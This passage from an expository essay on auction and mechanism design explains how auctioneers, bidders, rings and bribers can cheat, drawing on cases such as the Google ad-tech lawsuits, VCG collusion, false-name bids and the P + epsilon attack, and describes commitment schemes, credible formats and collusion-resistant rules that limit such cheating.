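The governments in those spectrum sales charged the prices their rules produced, and the bidders found ways round the rules. But an operator can cheat too. In the second-price auction for the painting, where Anna bid 100 and Ben bid 80, the auctioneer could invent a rival bid of 99 and charge Anna that. Anna couldn't tell, because she sees only her own bid, the painting and the bill, and these would be the same if Ben had bid 99.

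Vickrey observed in 1961 that a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder pays their own bid, is self-policing, while a second-price auction, in which they pay the second-highest bid, needs some arrangement to stop the auctioneer from breaking the rules. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) repeats the confession of a man who ran second-price auctions in Connecticut. A customer who trusted him mailed in high bids, and he charged the customer's full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower. The customer could not have known because he saw only his own bills.

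### Cheating that nobody can detect

Akbarpour and Li model an auctioneer who deals with each bidder privately, as if by telephone. A bidder knows what he and the auctioneer said to each other, whether he won, and what he paid. A deviation from the auctioneer's promised rules is safe if, for each bidder, an honest auctioneer could have produced the same observations with different rivals. A mechanism is credible if no safe deviation earns the auctioneer more, on average, than following the rules.

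In symbols, let $\theta_i$ be bidder $i$'s value and $\theta_{-i}$ the values of the others. Let $S_0$ be the honest strategy, $\hat S_0$ the deviation, and $o_i$ what bidder $i$ observes. The deviation is safe if, for every bidder and every combination of values, there is some $\hat\theta_{-i}$ such that

$$o_i(\hat S_0,\theta_i,\theta_{-i})=o_i(S_0,\theta_i,\hat\theta_{-i})$$

For Anna, $\theta_{-i}$ is Ben's true 80 and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ is the invented 99. The idea comes from Hurwicz, who in 1972 defined cheating by participants as behaviour they could make look legal by misrepresenting their own preferences. In Akbarpour and Li's version, the auctioneer misrepresents other people's preferences.

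The definition assumes that each bidder correctly observes whether he has the object and what he has paid. Akbarpour and Li note that this rules out an auctioneer who hires pickpockets or sells counterfeit copies to several winners.

### Two properties out of three

An auction is static if each bidder acts once, without learning anything about the others' actions, as with sealed bids. It is optimal if no other auction that bidders would join voluntarily has a higher expected revenue. Akbarpour and Li proved that an optimal auction can be any two of static, strategy-proof and credible, but never all three. Each pair leaves one familiar format, with a suitable reserve price:

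| Format | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

The result assumes that bidders have private values, drawn independently from the same distribution, and that only the winner pays. The distribution must also be regular, a technical condition under which the seller does best by setting one reserve price and selling to the highest bidder above it.

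The first-price auction is credible because the winner should pay what she bid, so she would know if the auctioneer charged her anything else. The auctioneer can still choose whom to sell to, but has no reason to break the rules because selling to the highest bidder brings in the most money. No other optimal static auction in this class is credible. If a winner who bid 100 could owe either 80 or 99, depending on the rival bids, the auctioneer would always claim that she owed 99. To remove that temptation, the winner's price must depend only on her own bid, which gives her a reason to bid less than her value.

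The ascending auction is credible for a different reason. The auctioneer can invent rival bids, which the trade calls chandelier bids and which Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out. But each invented bid might drive away the last real bidder. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and the seller has no use for the painting. Ben quits at 80 while Anna is still bidding, so her value lies somewhere between 80 and 100. The auctioneer can sell to her at 80, or pretend that Ben is still there and push the price up to $p$. Anna accepts with probability $(100-p)/20$, so the expected revenue is

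$$\frac{p\,(100-p)}{20}$$

This is 80 when $p$ is 80 and 45 when $p$ is 90. Once Anna has quit, the auctioneer cannot sell to her without revealing the trick.

Whether the auctioneer gains by cheating depends on the reserve price. The optimal reserve in this example is 50. If she set no reserve and Ben quit at 20, she would earn 20 by selling at once, but an average of $50\times 50/80$, or about 31, by pushing the price to 50. Akbarpour and Li's general proof also relies on the reserve being optimal. Honest bidding remains best for the bidders against any safe deviation, so if such a deviation were profitable, the auctioneer could announce it as the rules and earn more than the optimal auction does, which is a contradiction.

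### A seller with a secret

Akbarpour and Li also assume that everybody knows the optimal reserve price. That is doubtful in a house sale, because the lowest price worth accepting depends on what the house is worth to the owner, which bidders may not know. In *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) found that even the optimal first-price auction stops being credible when the seller's cost is private.

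Their example, scaled up to round numbers, has two bidders who each value the object at either 60 or 120, with equal chances. The seller's cost is either 0 or 42. In the optimal first-price auction, a seller with no cost sets a reserve of 60 and accepts bids of 60 or 100, while a seller with a cost of 42 sets a reserve of 120. Suppose the seller has no cost and the first bidder has bid 100. If she follows the rules, she will collect 100 whatever the second bidder does. If she tells the second bidder that her cost is high and the reserve is 120, he pays 120 half the time and she takes the first bidder's 100 otherwise, for an average of 110. The second bidder can't detect the lie, because a seller with a high cost would have told him the same thing.

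The first bidder can foresee this and will bid less, so the seller is worse off because nobody can trust her. With a continuous range of values and costs, Banchio and colleagues proved that no static auction is both optimal and credible. The ascending auction remains credible, because a seller who can go back to the first bidder does better by letting the two compete than by making the second an inflated offer. The descending or Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it, may not, because once the earlier bidders have declined, the seller can cut the reserve for the last one, who does not know he is the last.

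Announcing the reserve price publicly makes the first-price auction credible again, since the seller can no longer quote different reserves to different bidders. She might still make a deal with one bidder before the announcement. Banchio and colleagues show that the ascending auction remains credible even if she can make such a deal.

### Do sellers cheat when they can?

In *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, Dianat and Freer (2023) had 285 people play ten rounds of auctions in a laboratory at the University of East Anglia. Each auction had two buyers and one seller, who kept the revenue. The buyers' values ranged from 0 to 100 tokens, and 20 tokens were worth £1. Some groups played a first-price auction and others an honest second-price auction, with a computer applying the rules. In a third version, the instructions stated the second-price rule, but the seller saw both bids, chose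 the winner and could charge anything up to the winner's bid.

In theory, every seller in the third version charges the full bid, so buyers should bid half their value, as in a first-price auction. Of the 48 sellers, 23 always overcharged, 22 sometimes did and 3 never did. But only 6 charged the full bid every time, and on average sellers took 60 per cent of the gap between the two bids. Buyers bid about 83 per cent of their value, compared with 74 per cent in the first-price auction and 101 per cent in the honest second-price auction.

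Dianat and Freer suspected that sellers disliked breaking rules, so they ran the third version with 72 more people and left the pricing rule out of the instructions. The sellers had the same choices but took 27 percentage points more of the gap, and buyers bid 75 per cent of their value. Stating the rule without enforcing it had restrained the sellers a little.

An auction brought in 36 tokens on average under the honest second-price rule and 53 when the seller could cheat. In theory, buyers who expect cheating lower their bids until the seller gains nothing by it, but these buyers did not lower theirs nearly enough. However, the buyers had to take part, and Dianat and Freer rematched everyone anonymously each round so that no seller had a reputation to lose. A real auctioneer who cheats may lose customers, but may also gain far more than a few pounds.

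### When the official works for a bidder

The economists Yvan Lengwiler and Elmar Wolfstetter describe a fraud at New York's School Construction Authority, which bought building work through sealed bids. Officials opened the envelopes in public and read out the figures. If a contractor had bribed them, they saved his bid for last and then read out a false figure just below the lowest rival bid.

Suppose the contractor wrote 80 and the lowest rival wrote 100. The official reads out 99, the contractor wins, and the authority pays 19 more than it should. The rival hears that somebody bid 99 and has no reason to be suspicious. The contractor also takes no risk by writing a very low figure, because the official will raise it after seeing the other bids. The Australian bidders who submitted a ladder of bids and defaulted on the higher ones gained the same advantage.

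A sealed-bid purchase in which the winner is paid its own bid is the buyer's version of a first-price auction, which is credible. But the theorem assumes an operator who wants the best price for the seller. These officials wanted a share of the contractor's gain, and the bidder who had paid for the false reading was the only one who could have noticed it.

### Google's advertising auctions

Websites that carry ads, known in the industry as publishers, sell much of their ad space in auctions held while a page loads. Google runs AdX, an exchange that holds such auctions. It also runs DFP, the ad server that selects the ad for a publisher's page, and a tool that advertisers use to bid. Google therefore serves the seller and many of the buyers while running the auction between them.

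A group of states led by Texas alleges in a lawsuit that Google exploited this position through a secret programme called Bernanke, while AdX was supposedly holding second-price auctions. Suppose two advertisers using Google's tool bid 100 and 80, and the best outside bid is 50. The publisher should receive 80, less Google's fee. The states say Google would leave out the bid of 80 and pay the publisher based on 50, while still charging the winning advertiser 80. It would then use the difference to raise its customers' bids in auctions they would otherwise have lost. Google denies wrongdoing.

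If this happened, neither side could have detected it alone, because the advertiser's bill and the publisher's receipt each had an innocent explanation. Akbarpour and Li quote a 2017 article in the trade publication *Digiday* about a similar practice at online exchanges, which raised their minimum prices after seeing the bids. Buyers and publishers could not tell who was cheating them unless they compared their data. Akbarpour and Li prove more generally that an auctioneer has fewer ways to break the rules undetected when bidders can pool what they have observed, because a single explanation must fit everything the group has seen.

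Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019. That choice is consistent with the trilemma, because an auction that must finish in milliseconds has no time for ascending rounds, which leaves first-price as the credible option. This doesn't show that distrust caused the change. Google described it as a simplification, and other exchanges had already switched.

First-price bidding also protects only the buyer. Akbarpour and Li give the example of a middleman who earns a 10 per cent commission. The seller asks for 100, the middleman quotes the buyer 120, and if the buyer accepts, the middleman keeps the extra 20. The buyer pays the price he agreed to and the seller receives the price she asked for, so neither can catch the middleman without seeing the other's price.

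In April 2025, in the American government's competition case against Google, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that the company had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, but she rejected a further claim about advertiser networks. The core violation was tying Google's ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX, according to the National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*. Her remedies opinion of September 2026 prohibits several practices that Google used to enforce the tie. One of them, Last Look, let AdX see the best rival price before it bid. An exchange that knows the best rival bid is 80 can win with 81, even if it would otherwise have offered 95.

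The Justice Department argued that Google should have to sell AdX because nobody could trust it to run the exchange fairly. Brinkema refused to order a sale, writing that "lack of trust alone" cannot justify one, as the National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case* reports. Instead, Google must give publishers a data file for every ad it serves, showing the candidate prices, any adjustments and the reason the winner won. Publishers will also be able to get data on losing bids. If the file is accurate, it leaves much less room for an innocent explanation. Because Google will produce the file itself, a monitor with access to its source code and staff will check compliance for six years. Brinkema also expected pending private lawsuits to encourage Google to comply, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*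 (2026).

These obligations were not yet in force in mid-November 2026. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reported that the parties were still working through the final judgment and that Google intended to appeal the finding of liability. The government wanted Google to open AdX to rival software within six months, and Google wanted twelve (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*). The first private trial will not start until October 2027, according to *Google Gets Gannett, Daily Mail Ad Tech Trial Delayed* (Koenig, 2026).

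A newer case is more directly about false prices. The Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon shortly before the Google ruling, alleging that the company had "secretly inflated prices in its online search advertising auctions", according to Marketing Brew's *Google won’t have to sell off ad exchange in ad-tech monopoly case*. Amazon disputes the claim.

### Making the operator prove it

Cryptographic commitments are an alternative to trusting the operator or hiring somebody to watch it. A commitment fixes a bid while keeping it secret until the bidder reveals it. Anna combines her bid of 100 with a long random number and puts both through a hash function, a public calculation that is easy to perform but infeasible to reverse. She sends the auctioneer the result. If she had hashed the bid alone, the auctioneer could try every plausible bid until one matched. Later she reveals the bid and the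 random number, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that she hasn't changed her bid.

Matheus Ferreira and Matthew Weinberg used commitments in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020). In the first round, every bidder sends the auctioneer a commitment, and the auctioneer passes them all on to the bidders. In the second round, the bidders reveal their bids, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid or the reserve. The auctioneer can therefore no longer see Anna's bid of 100 and then invent a bid of 99.

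The auctioneer can, however, plant fake bidders in the first round. Suppose she commits to fake bids of 90, 99, 110 and 120. When Anna reveals her bid of 100, the auctioneer reveals the 90 and the 99 and pretends the other two bidders have disappeared, so Anna pays 99. Ferreira and Weinberg therefore require a deposit, which a bidder forfeits by failing to reveal. If the deposit is large enough, the auctioneer has to reveal all her fake bids, and with a fake bid of 110 she would lose the sale to Anna. A fake bid that she must reveal is only a secret reserve price, chosen before she knows what Anna will bid, and she gains nothing from it if the auction already has the best reserve.

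The auction is optimal, strategy-proof and credible, and it avoids the trilemma by taking two rounds and assuming secure commitments. The proof also requires the bidders' values to have a monotone hazard rate, which means roughly that as the price rises, a bidder who is still willing to pay becomes no less likely to drop out at the next small increase. Very high values are then rare, which limits what the auctioneer can gain by planting high bids and forfeiting some deposits. Ferreira and Weinberg proved that their construction fails for some regular distributions, so it covers fewer cases than the ascending auction.

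Their auction reveals the bids, and a seller may also want to hide her reserve price. *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms* (2023), by Ran Canetti, Amos Fiat and Yannai Gonczarowski, addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The operator commits to the rules, including any secret figures, and proves that the hidden rules have the promised property, such as strategy-proofness. After the bids come in, she proves that the outcome follows from those rules. A house seller could use this method to commit to one secret reserve in a second-price auction, where bidders don't need to know the reserve to bid honestly. The bidders would have to check that they had all received the same commitment, or she could again hold a different reserve for each of them.

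These methods don't require an honest operator, but they depend on other conditions. Bidders need software that generates random numbers properly, and they must return for the second round, with their deposits at stake. Messages must arrive on time, which is a problem on a blockchain if the parties who assemble the transactions can delay or reorder them. The cryptography must be secure in practice, and attackers have broken systems whose designers had proved them secure. A two-round auction may also be too slow for advertising.

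Commitments would have stopped the School Construction Authority's officials from reading 80 as 99, since anyone could have checked the figure. But unless the authority demanded deposits, the contractor could have submitted commitments to 80, 90 and 99 under three names and revealed only the one that suited him. A proof also covers only the bids that reach the operator. If a buying tool drops an advertiser's bid of 80 before it reaches the exchange, the exchange can truthfully prove that the second-highest bid it received was 50. The publisher could detect the dropped bid only if the advertisers made the commitments themselves and the publisher could see them.

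## What if participants collude, use several identities or take bribes?

The second-price proof doesn't cover bidders who act together, as when Anna paid Ben to stay out of the painting auction. In the more general VCG mechanism, bidders who should lose can even win and pay nothing by bidding high together.

### Two losers who win for nothing

Suppose a government uses the VCG mechanism to sell two licences. Bidder 1 wants to build a national network, so she values the pair at 10 and a single licence at nothing. Bidders 2 and 3 each value one licence at 2 and have no use for another. If everyone bids honestly, bidder 1 gets the pair, because 10 is more than 2 + 2. She pays 4, the total value the others would have received without her.

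Now suppose bidders 2 and 3 each bid 10. Their bids total 20, so each gets a licence. Without bidder 2, the most the others could have had is 10, either from giving bidder 1 the pair or from giving bidder 3 one licence. With bidder 2 present, bidder 3 still has his 10. Bidder 2 therefore pays

$$p_2=\max(10,\,10)-10=0$$

and the same calculation gives zero for bidder 3. Each gains 2, the seller loses 4, and licences worth 10 to bidder 1 go to people who value them at 4 in total.

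This example follows one in Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, which uses spectrum licences worth billions of dollars. The example doesn't contradict the VCG theorem, because neither bidder can gain by lying alone. If bidder 2 bids 10 while bidder 3 honestly bids 2, both still win, but bidder 2 pays 8 for a licence worth 2 to him.

The seller can't tell from the bids that anything is wrong, since honest bidders who valued a licence at 10 would have made the same bids. Those honest bidders would also have paid nothing, and if one of them had not bid, the seller would have earned 10 with only the other two bidders. Ausubel and Milgrom think revenue this low is enough to rule the mechanism out for most practical purposes.

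The problem arises because bidder 1 wants only the pair. If she valued each licence at 5 separately, bidders 2 and 3 would each pay 5 after bidding 10, and they would lose money. Ausubel and Milgrom show that losing bidders cannot profit in this way if licences are substitutes for every bidder, which means roughly that a rise in the price of one licence never makes a bidder want another less. But if even one bidder needs a package, losing bidders can profit for some values that the other bidders might have.

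### One bidder under two names

If one company that values each licence at 2 and the pair at 4 replaces bidders 2 and 3, it loses to bidder 1 when it bids honestly. But if it registers under two names and bids 10 under each, it gets both licences for nothing, without having to find or trust a partner.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call bids made under several identities false-name bids, and point out that creating a new identity on the internet takes only an email address. A bidder can gain from such bids without overstating its values. Suppose a company values each of two goods at 7 and both at 14, while a rival will pay 12 for the pair and nothing for one. If the company bids under its own name, it wins both goods and pays 12. If it bids its true value of 7 for one good under each of two names, it still wins both but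 pays 12 − 7 = 5 for each, or 10 in total.

Yokoo and colleagues also proved that the problem remains in every other efficient auction, meaning one in which the goods always go where their total value is highest. In their argument, the same rival bids 12 for the pair.

Suppose two separate people each want one good and value it at 7. An efficient auction gives them the goods, because their combined value of 14 exceeds the 12 that the best alternative allocation would produce. If one of them valued his good at only a little over 5, he would still win it, but the auction could not charge him more than that value or he would stay away. If it charged him more when his value was 7, he would claim the lower value. So each person pays about 5 at most.

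Next, suppose one company values each good at 7. It can pose as those two people and pay about 10 in total. To give it no reason to do so, the auction must charge it no more than about 10 for the pair when it bids under its own name. Now suppose the company instead values each good at 5.5 and the pair at 11. An efficient auction gives both goods to the rival, who values the pair at 12. But if the company claims to value each good at 7, it gets both for about 10 and gains about 1. An efficient auction therefore always leaves somebody a reason either to lie about their values or to use a second name.

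A government selling licences can use company records to check who the bidders are, but identities are harder to verify in an online marketplace. Sellers also use false names to bid up their own goods, which is known as shill bidding. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) cites an estimate that nearly 10 per cent of all bidders on eBay Motors are shills.

### Why VCG is rare

In 2007 the operations researcher Michael Rothkopf knew of nobody who had used the general VCG mechanism in real commerce, as opposed to simple second-price auctions. *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* (Rothkopf, 2007) includes collusion, false names and false bids by the auctioneer among its reasons. Rothkopf also describes a kind of cheating specific to two-sided markets. If an electricity supplier and a customer connect to the grid at the same point, they can both overstate their quantities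 and collect larger payments from the grid operator, who sees no difference in the net flow.

Several of Rothkopf's other reasons would apply even if everybody were honest. A bidder has to value every combination of goods, and 20 licences make 1,048,575 combinations. Finding the best allocation may then take too much computing, and an approximate answer removes the incentive to bid truthfully. Bidders may also be short of money. Rothkopf once advised a company that valued a spectrum licence at $85 million but could finance a bid of only $65 million.

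Honest bids can also hurt a bidder after the auction. Suppose a builder offers to do a project for its true cost of $100 million and the next-lowest offer is $150 million. The builder wins and receives $150 million, but if the bids are public, its unions, banks and suppliers know that it has $50 million to spare when they negotiate with it. It would have been better off claiming a higher cost. The proof that honest bidding is best does not account for these negotiations.

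The computing burden can't fully explain why VCG is rare. Ausubel and Milgrom note that other auctions that allow bids on packages have been used to buy school milk in Chile and bus services in London. Rothkopf says that how much each reason matters depends on the sale, and he accepts that VCG may sometimes be a useful approximation. A company buying supplies from many small bidders may not care about a gap between bids that would embarrass a government.

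### Programs that lost on purpose

Participants that share an owner can collude without paying each other. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of many rounds. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of this game, and a program called tit-for-tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

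Graham Kendall of the University of Nottingham organised a twentieth-anniversary competition in 2004. Random errors now changed some moves, and researchers could enter more than one program. *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grossman, 2004) reports that 60 of the 223 entries came from a team at the University of Southampton. The programs could communicate only through their moves, so each Southampton program opened with a fixed sequence of five to ten moves that the others would recognise. US West had signalled in much the same way with the last digits of its spectrum bids.

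Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) explain in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* that when an ordinary team member recognised a leader, it cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected. Over 200 rounds, ignoring the opening moves and errors, the leader would score 1,000 and the member nothing, whereas two cooperating players would score 600 each. Against a player outside the team, an ordinary member defected continually, which limited that player to at most 1 point a round. Because errors could garble the opening sequence, the team used error-correcting codes from telecommunications.

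Southampton took the top three places, and its sacrificed programs finished at the bottom. The team had entered more helpers than it needed and estimated that about 20 programs would have been enough to win. Kendall said that no rule forbade the strategy and that he thought collusion between entrants was impossible to prevent.

The sacrifice lowered the pair's combined score from 6 points a round to 5, but the team wanted one program to finish first and didn't care about the total. The television companies in the incentive auction did something similar when they withheld one station to get a better price for another. In both cases, a single team or company made the decisions for several participants in the model.

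Tit-for-tat's reputation rested on experiments, not on a theorem guaranteeing that it would win. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025) simulated thousands of tournaments with over 195 strategies and reports that a strategy's success depends heavily on its opponents. Southampton had supplied more than a quarter of the opponents in the tournament it entered.

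### A bribe that costs nothing

A briber can sometimes succeed without the agreement among participants that a conspiracy usually needs. Some blockchain designs ask users to vote on a fact and reward those who vote with the majority. Honest voting is then a Nash equilibrium, because a voter who expects the others to tell the truth earns the reward by doing the same. In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) describes how an outsider could overturn this equilibrium for free, an idea he credits to Andrew Miller.

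Suppose the true answer is 0, and a voter earns $P$ for siding with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber wants the answer to be 1. He promises to pay $P$ plus a small amount $\varepsilon$ to everyone who votes 1, but only if 1 loses. A voter then faces these payoffs:

| What most others do | You vote 0 | You vote 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote 0, no bribe | $P$ | 0 |
| Vote 1, no bribe | 0 | $P$ |
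| Vote 0, bribe on offer | $P$ | $P+\varepsilon$ |
| Vote 1, bribe on offer | 0 | $P$ |

With the bribe on offer, voting 1 pays better however most others vote. Voters don't have to expect the briber to succeed, because he compensates them if 1 loses. If everybody therefore votes 1, then 1 wins and he pays nothing.

The voters have to believe that the briber would pay. With 99 voters, a reward of 10 and an $\varepsilon$ of 1, at most 49 people can vote 1 and lose, so he needs $49 \times (10 + 1) = 539$ in reserve. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out automatically when its conditions are met, could hold that sum where everyone could see it.

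The table leaves out close votes. DanielVarga's *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* (2015), a post on the forum LessWrong, drew the objection that another equilibrium exists, in which 50 people vote 0 and 49 vote 1. If any of the 50 switched, 1 would win and that voter would still earn only 10, so none of them has a reason to switch. The true answer, 0, wins and the briber has to pay the full 539. Buterin replied that such a balance could not last among many confused and imperfectly rational players, and that he prefers to assume that no single voter decides the result. That assumption seems reasonable for a large vote but not for a committee of five, whose members may well expect to cast the deciding vote and may care about the answer.

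Miners are the computer operators who add transactions to blockchains such as Bitcoin. In *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, Newman concludes that an attacker can bribe a majority of small miners for less than earlier estimates implied, because each one hardly affects whether the attack succeeds and bears little of the damage if it does. Spreading power among many participants protects a system against any one of them, but it also gives each less reason to refuse a bribe.

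Voters could try to exploit the briber by agreeing that 51 per cent of them will vote for the truth and 49 per cent will collect his money. Buterin points out that each voter would then prefer to be in the 49 per cent, and if enough of them switch, the briber wins. A better defence, which he credits to Paul Sztorc, requires each voter to put down a large deposit. The losing side forfeits more of its deposits when the vote is closer. If voters stand to lose 1,000, a promise of 11 is no longer enough to persuade them. The briber must promise more than the deposit and show that he has the money, though he still pays nothing if he wins.

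Buterin applied the same reasoning to Bitcoin, where miners then earned 25 bitcoins for a block on the version of the record that prevailed. An attacker could promise 25.01 bitcoins to anyone who backed his version if it lost. The attack shows that the incentives alone don't protect the system. Buterin acknowledged that Bitcoin had survived anyway, perhaps because enough miners were altruistic to make attackers doubt they would succeed.

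### Do conspiracies fall apart?

Whether members of a conspiracy want to cheat one another depends on the auction. Such cheating is one common reason given for why conspiracies are fragile, and the other is that high profits attract outsiders. Suppose Ben agrees to bid nothing for the painting in return for a bribe from Anna, leaving Carla's 50 as the next-highest bid. In a second-price auction, Anna still bids 100. If Ben bids 80 after all, he loses anyway, and Anna sees from the price that she owes him nothing. In a first-price auction, Anna profits from the deal only if she bids low, say 51. Ben can then bid 52 and gain 28.

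Rothkopf uses an example of this kind to argue that rings are more stable in second-price auctions. Marshall and Marx (2006) support him with a formal model in *Bidder collusion*. In their model, a ring that cannot control its members' bids can still end all competition among them in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price one. The property that makes honest bidding safe also protects the ring, because its strongest member can safely bid her full value, and the others then gain nothing by betraying the ring.

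Real rings have also found ways to manage their members. In the 1990s, eleven wholesale stamp dealers ran a ring at American auctions until the authorities prosecuted them. Before each sale, the dealers submitted sealed bids to an agent, and the highest bid on each lot set the ring's limit at the public sale. The agent, or someone the agent had arranged, then bid there. If the ring won, the lot went to the dealer with the highest internal bid. If the lot cost less than the ring's internal price, he shared part of the saving with the others. In a 2010 study of the ring's records, John Asker found that dealers exaggerated their internal bids to collect larger shares, so the ring sometimes paid too much. The members cheated one another, as predicted in the reply, but the ring kept going. A single case cannot show how often rings last, and those that collapse early leave fewer records for a court.

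Outsiders are a more serious threat to the two losing bidders in the VCG example. Suppose a newcomer who values one licence at 3 joins. If bidders 2 and 3 still bid 10 each, they displace the newcomer, and each pays 3 for a licence worth 2. They risk this loss because they can't see the newcomer's sealed bid in advance. An outsider who values a licence at less than 2 only reduces their profit.

The argument about members cheating doesn't apply to a bidder with two names or a team of programs with one author, because neither involves separate interests. It doesn't apply to the bribed voters either, because they never made an agreement they could break.

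### The price of preventing collusion

A designer might instead look for rules under which no group can gain by lying. A standard requirement, called group strategy-proofness, is that any group lie that makes one member better off must make another worse off. *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents* (Goldberg and Hartline, 2004) shows that rules meeting this requirement can still reward collusion when members can pay each other. Suppose that producing a digital good costs $100, and the rule splits the cost equally among the largest group of buyers who will all pay their share. One person values a copy at $0.99, 98 people value it at $1, and one values it at $100. If everyone bids honestly, only the last person buys a copy, at the full $100. If the first person bids $1 instead, all 100 people get a copy for $1 each. The first person loses a cent and the last gains $99,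 so a small payment from the last to the first leaves both better off.

Goldberg and Hartline therefore asked which mechanisms prevent any group from raising its members' combined gain by lying. They considered single-parameter problems, in which each participant either gets what she wants or doesn't, and one number describes what it is worth to her. Even a mechanism that only has to prevent such gains by pairs must use posted prices, meaning that the seller offers each person a take-it-or-leave-it price that doesn't depend on anyone else's bid.

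The proof shows that if Ben's bid affected Anna at all, they could profit from it. Let $x(b)$ be the probability that Ben wins with a bid of $b$. If his value is $v$, a false bid of $b$ costs him at most

$$(b-v)\big(x(b)-x(v)\big)$$

Anna's gain from the lie can't exceed this cost, or the pair would lie and share the profit. Now divide the distance from $v$ to $b$ into $k$ equal steps. The limit must hold for every value Ben might have, so it applies to each step separately. Adding up the steps shows that Anna's total gain is at most

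$$\frac{(b-v)\big(x(b)-x(v)\big)}{k}$$

Since $k$ can be as large as we like, her gain can't be more than zero. The same argument in the opposite direction shows that it can't be less than zero. Ben's bid therefore has no effect on what Anna can expect.

This restriction is severe when goods are scarce. Suppose one painting has ten possible buyers. Each buyer's chance of getting it must not depend on the others' bids, and the ten chances can add up to no more than 1. At least one buyer therefore has a chance of 1 in 10 or less, even if she is the only person who wants the painting. Offering it to people in turn doesn't prevent bribes. Suppose Ben values the painting at 80, Anna values it at 100, and Ben has first refusal at 60. Anna can pay Ben 30 to decline and then buy it for 60, which leaves her 10 ahead. Ben gets 30 instead of the 20 he would have gained by buying.

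A seller of digital goods can make unlimited copies, but she must still set her prices without using the bids. If buyers' values can range from 1 to 100, Goldberg and Hartline's result implies that every such pricing scheme, including random ones, will for some set of buyers earn on average at most about 22 per cent of what the best single price would. This is a worst case, and a seller who already knows roughly what buyers will pay may do much better.

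Goldberg and Hartline also found a way to relax the requirement. Suppose 1,000 people bid at least a certain price, and five of them collude. The auction rounds the count down to the nearest mark on a coarse scale with a random starting point, and it uses only rounded counts to choose the price. The five colluders can change the rounded count only if their bids move the true count past a mark. If each mark is double the one before, the probability of this at any one price is about 1.4 per cent. Small groups can therefore rarely gain in a large sale. When the number of units is limited, a related auction secures at least a thirty-second of the best possible total value on average. That guarantee is low, but the auction may usually do better. Neither version helps when only one item, such as a painting, is for sale.

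Another way to relax the requirement is to consider only collusion that is voluntary and gives each member a reason to be truthful within the group. *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices* (Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick, 2024) applies this idea to the fees that users pay to have transactions recorded on a blockchain, where users may collude with whoever assembles the block. Even with a single bidder and this narrower definition of collusion, the mechanisms that meet the requirement are again posted prices.

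## What if the facts that decide the payments can be manipulated?

In the auctions described so far, the bids decide who pays what. Other mechanisms base payments on a measured fact, such as a temperature, a quantity of gas or how ill a patient is. A participant who can change that fact, or the instrument that measures it, may earn more by doing so than by behaving as the designer intended. The theory is clearest for mechanisms that pay people for forecasts.

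### Paying for an honest forecast

Suppose a farmer wants to know the chance of rain tomorrow. A proper scoring rule pays a forecaster according to her forecast and the weather that follows, and it makes her expected payment highest when she reports the probability she believes. One version of the best-known rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, works as follows. If she reports a probability $r$, she receives $100[1-(1-r)^2]$ if it rains and $100[1-r^2]$ if it stays dry. If she believes the chance of rain is $q$, she expects

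$$100\big[1-q(1-r)^2-(1-q)r^2\big]=100\big[1-q(1-q)-(r-q)^2\big]$$

Her report affects only the last term, which costs her nothing when $r=q$. If she believes the chance of rain is 70 per cent, she expects 79 from reporting that belief and 70 from claiming to be certain of rain.

A prediction market produces forecasts by having people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If traders think the event has a 20 per cent chance, the contract sells for about 20 cents, as Zonebourse's *Pourquoi un capteur météo français est au cœur d’un scandale crypto* explains. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher expects to profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

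In both cases, the argument for honesty treats $q$ as fixed, much as the second-price proof treats the rivals' highest bid as fixed. The forecaster must not be able to change the weather or the rain gauge. Suppose she believes the chance of rain is 50 per cent, and so expects 75 for an honest forecast. If she can pour water into the gauge, she can forecast a 100 per cent chance of rain and collect 100. She gains if getting to the gauge costs her less than 25. Her forecast is still honest, because she believes the gauge will show rain.

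The same problem arises under any proper scoring rule, not just Brier's. The most a forecaster can expect to earn is always a convex function of $q$, which means that its graph never bends downwards, so it is highest at one end of its range, where the outcome is certain. Convexity rewards a forecaster for making the outcome more predictable as well as for finding out more.

The incentive can be much larger in a market. If a contract costs $0.01, a trader can spend $100 on 10,000 contracts, which pay $10,000 if the event happens. If he can make the event happen by changing a reading, he profits as long as the tampering costs less than $9,900. If his method works only half the time, the limit falls to $4,900, and any risk of prison lowers it further. At a price of 50 cents, the same $100 would buy only 200 contracts and earn him at most $100. For a given stake, tampering is therefore most profitable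 when the other traders are almost sure of the result.

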